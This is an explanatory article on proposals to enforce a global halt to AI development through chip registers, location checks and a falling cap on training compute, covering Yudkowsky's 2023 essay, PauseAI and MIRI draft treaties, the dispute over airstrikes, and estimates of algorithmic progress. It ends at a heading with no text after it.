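# Tracking AI chips and lowering a global compute cap to enforce a halt to AI development

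## March 2023: Yudkowsky's proposal and the dispute over force

In "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", published in TIME on 29 March 2023, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. He expected that an AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone if anyone built it under conditions like those of the time. Under his proposal, governments would track the specialised chips used for training and cap the amount of computation anyone could use to train a single system. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

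The essay was a reply to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he did not sign. He estimated that making superhuman AI safe could well take thirty years, and he thought a failed first attempt would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. A halt of that length needs enforcement measures that a six-month pause does not, because chips spread and training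 methods improve over decades.

### What a training run is and why large ones need thousands of chips

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. A program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and doesn't change the parameters. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's definition of a training run includes both the first large run and post-training, the further training that follows it.

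Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for AI work, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format that the draft treaty uses to count FLOP.

In November 2025, a team at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 chip running at half its top speed would need about 256 years to do that much computation, and a thousand such chips would need about three months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty-five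 times as large, would occupy 25,000 chips for the same three months.

The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them close together and link them with fast networks. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost roughly $31 million, excluding the building and electricity. A large run is therefore expensive and easy to notice. Only a few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could in principle track them from the factory.

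Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less computing, works against these measures. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing required falls about threefold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100 units of computing to train today and the legal limit is 50. On that trend, the same model would need only 50 units in less than eight months, and anyone could then lawfully train it under the same limit. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

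### The measures and how they depend on one another

Yudkowsky set out the enforcement plan in seven sentences, starting with a shutdown of all large GPU clusters and all large training runs. This is the only measure with an immediate effect. If the clusters stayed open, their operators could exceed a compute ceiling within months. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets existing chips keep running under supervision, but they concede that a state that left the agreement could then start training quickly. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the industry behind them, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

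Closing large clusters would not stop a developer willing to train for longer on fewer chips. A hundred H100s can do the work of a thousand if they run ten times as long, so they would take about two and a half years to complete the DeepSeek-R1 run from the example above. A ceiling on total FLOP applies however the developer spreads the work over chips and months. The ceiling has to fall over time because of algorithmic progress, which is the reason Yudkowsky gave for lowering it.

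Exceptions for governments and militaries would defeat the plan, since states can afford the largest clusters and a rival has no way to tell an exempt military project from a race. Yudkowsky wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He would have liked to exempt AI systems trained only on problems in biology, and never on text from the internet, but was willing to drop that exemption if it complicated matters. The agreements between countries are meant to stop developers from moving abroad. He made the same point more bluntly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he wrote that the danger to everyone else would be just as great if data centres were legal only in Iceland.

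The compute ceiling depends on Yudkowsky's proposal to "track all GPUs sold." A computation leaves little trace outside the building where it happens, but inspectors can count chips, and a register of them would narrow the search to places that hold enough to break the limit. Without a register, enforcement would rest on what developers chose to report. Officials would also need the ceiling, because a register alone would only show who owned the chips.

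None of this gives the member states any control over a country that refuses to join. Yudkowsky wrote that, in that case, the member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky later said that TIME gave him one day to write the piece, and he left most of the design open. He did not specify the ceiling, the size at which a cluster counts as large, how fast the ceiling should fall, or what body would decide this. Whoever lowers the ceiling would have to know how fast methods are improving, including methods that companies keep secret. He proposed lowering the ceiling to offset better algorithms but, unlike both 2025 drafts, did not propose restricting the research that produces them.

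Yudkowsky's wording on chips applies more easily to future sales than to chips that customers already own. Scher and colleagues argue that a register of new chips cannot be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's total. Yudkowsky also did not discuss whether he wanted to restrict inference, though closing every large cluster would end much of the commercial use of existing models. A ceiling on training has no effect on models that developers have already trained. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to act early, because once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, or can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive inspection.

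### The dispute over force

Much of the public reaction focused on the sentence about airstrikes and one in the next paragraph, where Yudkowsky wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that reduced the risk of large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described him as urging governments to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that continued the research. In an addendum of 31 March, he rejected that reading. He explained that he meant a conventional strike, that the nuclear risk was that the other side might retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He had contributed to the confusion in an earlier interview, when he brought nuclear weapons into an imagined treaty between the United States and China while thinking aloud about what a successful ban might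 look like. He later withdrew the remark and apologised for it in a statement that appears among the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

Other critics called the proposal a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered on 30 March that every law is ultimately backed by force, that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people, and that an honest advocate should state these harms so that others can argue they are too great. In the 2026 essay he argued that legal force is predictable, unlike attacks by individuals, because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid the punishment. He added that such attacks would not work, because if one ruined a company, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers.

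More serious critics accepted that he meant lawful, conventional force and still thought the risk too great. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk, one commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* granted that the policy made sense for someone who put the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent. The commenter put the chance below 20 per cent, called the policy "absolutely insane" for anyone with that view, and said that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal.

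Suppose destroying a data centre lowers the chance of human extinction by *d*, and the strike has a chance *w* of starting a nuclear war. If nuclear war counts as half as bad as extinction, the strike is worth its risk only when *d* is greater than *w*/2. With a 10 per cent chance of war, *d* must exceed 5 percentage points. The figures are only illustrative, but with these numbers, supporting the strike doesn't require near certainty of doom. It does require believing that one building carries a large part of the danger and that destroying it removes that part permanently. A person who puts the total danger at 20 per cent, spread over many developers and many years, can reasonably doubt both.

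The threat might also fail. A nuclear power may take an ultimatum for a bluff, and may fear that giving in would invite another. It could respond by hiding its data centres and speeding up its research. The threat would then have raised the risk of war, and *d* would be close to zero or even negative.

Yudkowsky replies that the great powers should make the threat clear long in advance, because wars often begin when one government misjudges what another will fight over. His example in 2026 was North Korea, which had around fifty nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argued, diplomats should tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it shut down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike. But this example is easier than the general case, since it sets one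 isolated state against two united superpowers. His 2023 example, a Russia determined to retaliate, is much harder, because war could follow even if Russia understood the threat.

Defenders on the forum stressed that force would come only after other measures. They expected that once the major countries had signed, smaller ones would mostly give in to diplomacy or, failing that, to economic sanctions. One compared the plan with the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that a state that stayed outside the convention and openly built biological weapons could also expect pressure, up to military action in some circumstances.

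The record of nuclear non-proliferation supports them in part. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, Osirak, in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and neither attack led to a general war. Scher and colleagues add the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. The countries attacked were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so these cases offer little guidance on a strike against a nuclear power. The legal basis for such strikes is also weak. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and he offered Osirak as a precedent. A reader replied under *Pausing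 AI Developments Isn't Enough* that no treaty had authorized that raid and that it was unlawful.

Both 2025 drafts turn the airstrike sentence into treaty language, in an article called "Protective Actions". A state may act on credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Permitted actions range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military action that disables or destroys AI hardware. The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. The book's draft defines unauthorised AI development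 that breaks the compute cap's training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an illegal training run could be enough to trigger the article.

Scher and colleagues write that they could have left all this unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they think deterrence works better when states know the consequences, and a written article can include safeguards against abuse. The safeguards have gaps. An Executive Council reviews each action, but in the November draft its initial members are the United States and China, the two states most likely to carry one out. Parties to the agreement also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but this does not bind a target outside the agreement. Both drafts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not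 an armed attack.

Force also has a practical limit. The book's draft requires monitoring for any cluster above the capacity of sixteen H100s, which three eight-chip servers in one building already exceed. A missile can disable a campus with 25,000 chips, but three servers fit in a back room, where a police search would be more useful than an airstrike if someone knew where to look. As the cap falls, smaller clusters can violate it, and enforcement depends more on finding them.

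## 2023 to mid-2025: the pause campaign, draft treaties and ways to track chips

In the two years after Yudkowsky's essay, campaigners and policy researchers worked on questions it had left open, including where to set the compute cap and how to track chips.

### PauseAI's limit at GPT-4's level

The campaign group PauseAI (2024), which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, proposed a treaty for every UN member state to sign. The treaty would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. If nobody found a way to do that, the ban would be permanent. In the October 2024 version, a system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over 10¹² parameters, takes over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.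 A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 2,500 H100 chips for three months.

The limits on parameters and FLOP are fixed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer who spent 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026 could match a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from two years earlier. The capability test might catch such a model, but only if someone correctly predicted its abilities before training. Inspectors can't check that prediction by counting, as they can with chips.

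PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. To slow this fall in cost, it asks governments to consider limiting advances in hardware, such as lithography, chip design and photonic chips, and the publication of more efficient algorithms. It suggests that governments could enforce the publication ban much as they suppress illegal pornography. But such material still circulates, and a useful algorithm may fit on a few pages. Companies could also keep their discoveries secret and still use them, while regulators would see less of the progress they need to measure.

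The agency would also have to approve much smaller training runs, and PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the data, and about twenty tokens per parameter make efficient use of the chips. A billion-parameter model would then need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 at half its top speed could do in about three days, so enforcing the rule would mean monitoring individual chips.

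To detect violations, PauseAI relies on GPU tracking, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, inspections and several other methods. Its list closely matches the ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which sorts them by whose cooperation they require. A government can use satellite and infrared images, informants, power data, customs records and financial intelligence without the suspected state's consent. Inspections need that consent, and automatic reports from chips need the manufacturers' help. Each method has weaknesses. For example, a state can put a data centre underground, buy through shell companies or use older chips. Wasil and colleagues expect a combination of methods to cover the gaps, but warn that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations. A lower cap would therefore depend more on the methods that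 need consent.

### Caps that can change, and the dispute over an exemption

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 with a much lower cap. It would ban civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. One H100 at half speed could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about 23 days. The parties would review the ban's threshold at least once a year to account for algorithmic progress. This review brings the treaty closer to Yudkowsky's falling ceiling, although the draft has no formula for lowering the threshold and the parties could also raise it. The treaty would take effect once two states had ratified it, and any party could leave on six months' notice. Parties would report their own "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a phrase the draft does not define.

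The physicist Anthony Aguirre wanted indefinite limits on training compute and on the speed at which a trained network may run. The speed limit would also restrict existing models. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) put GPT-4's training at about 10²⁵ FLOP and suggested that this might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. He also cited an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate is right, PauseAI's limit would have ruled out GPT-4. He noted that a developer who starts from an existing model can need considerably less compute.

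The caps count operations at different numerical precisions. Aguirre used 16-bit arithmetic, while Miotti and Wasil defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Since the speed of AI hardware can vary tenfold or more with precision and chip design, an agency would need rules for converting between formats. Otherwise a developer could choose the format that made a run look smallest.

Meindertsma co-wrote a later plan for a "Compute Pause Button", *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial cap that regulatory proposals often cite. Its main addition is a way to revise the cap. An expert panel would test models on a broad set of tasks and adjust the cap when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. If the previous best had needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and a new model needed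 a quarter of that, the panel could cut the cap to a quarter as well.

This gives the panel something to measure, but only after a developer has trained the more efficient model and let others test it. A company that expected a lower cap as a result would have a reason to hide the improvement. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. The delay before a model can be tested is another reason for one.

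Some supporters of a cap also wanted an exception to it. In a policy paper, Miotti and Wasil had suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single international laboratory that could train above the limit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Their treaty omits the consortium, but the agency it plans would study very powerful systems and could lift the ban once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. Wasil and colleagues also consider an agreement in which states would assign certain advanced work to a joint project and ban that work everywhere else.

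Yudkowsky had ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries. A joint laboratory would answer part of his objection, because rival states would take part and could see whether the project was racing. States might also give up their own programmes more readily if they had a share in a common one. But if he is right that the first superhuman AI would kill everyone, it would do so even if a joint laboratory trained it.

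A reader of the treaty draft argued that no threshold could justify exempting the consortium's joint laboratory from the compute cap. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If nobody can be sure that exceeding it is safe, the consortium can't be sure either. A supporter could reply that the laboratory could move above the cap in small steps, with better security and no commercial pressure. That would reduce some risks, but it's a weak answer for anyone who expects no second chance after a failure. The exemption would also make enforcement harder, because the laboratory would hold chips and models worth stealing, and a state that withdrew could take home what its researchers had learned.

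### What a halt shares with compute governance

Both the cap and the tracking draw on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, traces the reasoning behind this approach to Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other researchers. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of power. Governments can exclude buyers by restricting chip sales, and they can count the floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run uses. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because people can copy them.

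The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated production of advanced processors, and fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips in the relevant class. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Ansari warns that hardware controls will become much less effective if production spreads to more countries.

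Regulators mostly use this leverage for other purposes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it still lets them train. Because the compute used for leading models has been doubling about every six months, a fixed threshold covers more and more of them, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the aim is to single out the largest models, but a halt requires a threshold that is lowered over time.

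American export controls also conflict with a halt because they deny China advanced chips, while Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Both policies can use the same tracking tools, but a government has reason to doubt that verification is neutral if it relies on tools that were used to enforce an embargo against it.

### Following a chip from the factory

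A complete system would identify each chip at the factory, record its owner, log every transfer, check its location and, eventually, limit what it can do. Ansari rates twenty such hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative.

Inspectors can count the chips a factory produces and record an identifier for each one. Nvidia already fuses cryptographic keys into the H100 during manufacture. Tiny physical differences between chips might also identify them, but that needs more research. A registry would list each chip's owner until the chip was destroyed, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Ansari thinks a registry is achievable in the near term because it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

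The record is most likely to have gaps where chips change hands. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University said that every transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, his interviewer, Tavenner (2026), cites one estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all equivalent to H100s, they could fill 180 clusters of 2,500 chips, each large enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers must infer the total from known cases. Customs data can already help investigators find suspicious routes.

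Location checks can expose a false record. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying its secret key or answering from another place with the chip's help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judged a software version feasible and fairly cheap in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Ansari reports an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers.

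Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. According to Tavenner, they also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

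These results concern smuggling, which is an easier problem than enforcing a cap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but an area that size can contain many data centres, and enforcing a cap requires knowing which chips are working together. A disconnected chip sends no reply, so inspectors would have reason to question its last registered owner but would not know where the chip is.

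Mechanisms on the chip could limit its use. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip stops working unless a regulator renews the allowance. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A related proposal would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. Because a cap applies to a whole training run, inspectors would also have to connect the work of thousands of chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips periodically save snapshots of the model's parameters, so that inspectors could check samples against the developer's account of the training.

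None of these on-chip controls is ready. Ansari says metering, off-switches and proof-of-training methods are still being researched, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If AI methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly 400-fold to 6,600-fold over those five and a half to eight years. Early enforcement would therefore have to rely on what already works, mainly inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' records and sales controls. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise the work.

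### What governments require in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it still considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that overseas data centres need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. If these are the points used in earlier export rules, under which an H100 scores nearly 16,000, the limit is about 760 H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months.

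On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records feed Commerce Department audits. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no date for the requirement.

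Congress may soon make checks on exported chips compulsory through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Rules Committee (2025) version, published that August, would have required chips to have a location verification mechanism before export. The looser text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some means of detecting illegal diversion, which could be periodic audits instead of location pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners can move chips before an audit unless inspectors arrive at random or at short notice.

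The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill but had not released the final text. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is likely to become law (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act would apply to chips shipped abroad. Owners in the United States, home to nearly all the leading AI companies, would not have to prove where their chips were, and the act would not limit the size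 of training runs.

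## November 2025: a full draft agreement and the arithmetic of a falling cap

After Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a draft agreement, dated November 2025, that is the most detailed plan for combining a register of chips with a cap on training. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

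### The limits and the register

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit Miotti and Wasil chose in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first check the training code. The agreement's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been at four times the limit. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

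A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, including further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download some of these, so governments can't stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from substantially modifying them.

The draft also specifies how to count operations in different numerical formats, which earlier caps did not. Developers would count either the operations they perform or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

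The register supports the cap by covering all but slow clusters. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member state would have to find and register every cluster on its territory faster than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored site. The register would list locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving registered chips would require 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

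Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory through packaging and assembly to a monitored site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check whether the owner had described it correctly. If they couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

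People could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside the monitored sites. MIRI bases that limit on the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is twice its 16-bit speed. At half of the 8-bit speed, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but it would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is long enough that few people would attempt it.

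The post-training limit has a much smaller margin. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and their owner could start from a downloaded model trained with far more compute. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters this small.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

These figures assume the methods of 2025. The agreement has no fixed schedule for lowering the cap, but if the aim is to hold the capability of new models constant, the cap after *t* years must be

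C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the starting cap and *g* is the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces the required compute each year. MIRI uses *g* = 3. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. It would reach 10²² when gᵗ = 100, which takes 4.2 years. By then, the ban would start at the level where the draft only begins monitoring.

The permitted cluster would become a problem sooner, because after two years at *g* = 3, 16 H100s could reach the lowered cap in 81 days instead of 730. To preserve the original two-year margin, the permitted cluster would have to shrink at the same rate as the cap, to fewer than two H100s after two years and to a single one after two and a half. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach the level of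 home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips also deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the cost of a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires.

The value of *g* is very uncertain. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used data on pre-training (a model's first large training run) from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6. The paper combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability, then uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much a model's score rises with compute. It attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. Its estimates range from 1 to 50 because they depend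 heavily on which Llama family is used.

Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× per year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. A month after releasing the agreement, MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any developer had needed to reach a given test score. This method gave rates of 16× to 60× on data from 2023 to 2025. The author expected 20× for the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

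A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because its results for individual capability levels ranged from about 1 to more than 19,000. Newer models may also score well because developers train them for the tests. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress, and predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over a year for one model's score.

The method measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The agreement lets people keep using older models, so developers could still do this, which makes the catch-up rate more relevant to the cap.

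| Yearly factor *g* | Estimate | Time for the cap to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time for 16 H100s to reach the cap two years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others, 2024 | 4.2 years | 81 days |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 20 days |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2 years | 7 days |
| 20 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 1.5 years | 2 days |

The formula also assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds at larger scales, some of the measured progress came from developers using more compute, and a cap would prevent more such gains. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, the researchers estimate that efficiency grows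 by a factor of only 2.23 a year, and at that rate the hundredfold fall would take 5.7 years. But their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they did not account for better data or post-training.

### A low starting cap, emergency changes and a ban on research

MIRI sets the starting cap below the level of leading models to leave a margin for error and for progress before the agreement takes effect. Starting ten times lower adds 2.1 years to that margin at *g* = 3, but only nine months at *g* = 20. MIRI imagined that governments would need one or two years to bring the agreement into force. A developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the cap about 15 months after that model's release at *g* = 3, or in less than six months at *g* = 20.

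Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require. Existing scaling laws predict how a model's errors on text decline as compute grows, but not when a particular ability will appear, and they assume fixed methods and data. MIRI accepts that its limits are a bet that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts, and that 10²² FLOP will remain too little even if some people secretly improve those methods.

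If the limits proved too high, the head of the technical body could immediately lower both them and the permitted cluster size. An emergency change would last 30 days and then need the approval of the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could veto it and so restore the old cap. This procedure is fast enough for a sudden discovery on the scale of the transformer, provided the technical body hears about it. The body could test new models to see whether the limits were still adequate, but a developer using an illegal method would be unlikely to submit its models.

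The research ban is meant to make such changes rare by bringing *g* close to 1. Yudkowsky thought a halt might need to last thirty years. For the cap to fall no more than a hundredfold in that time, progress would have to slow to about 17 per cent a year.

The ban would cover research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run over many sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors would check their code against it.

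### Whether a cap speeds up the search for efficient methods

Critics argue that a compute cap gives researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute. If researchers find them, dangerous training could spread from a few large companies to many small groups that are harder to watch.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives this objection some support. Barnett, who wrote the agreement with three others, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s or fewer, and nine required almost no training compute. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 42 minutes at the speed MIRI assumes.

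These figures exclude failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The compute behind new methods has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so future innovations may be harder to develop under a cap, but researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Barnett added together all the experiments behind each innovation, whereas the agreement limits each run separately, so his totals overstate how much it would restrict research. He concludes that a compute cap alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would need to combine it with legal restrictions.

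The approved list weakens the commercial incentive, because a company couldn't use a newly discovered method in any lawful run above 10²² FLOP. The incentive would remain for anyone training below that level or in secret. To find them, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. But they admit that intelligence agencies could miss a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware. A research ban could probably slow progress a great deal, since most researchers want legal jobs and colleagues who can build on their work. Holding progress to 17 per cent a year for decades would be much harder, and MIRI has no evidence that any government could do it.

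### The danger of abuse

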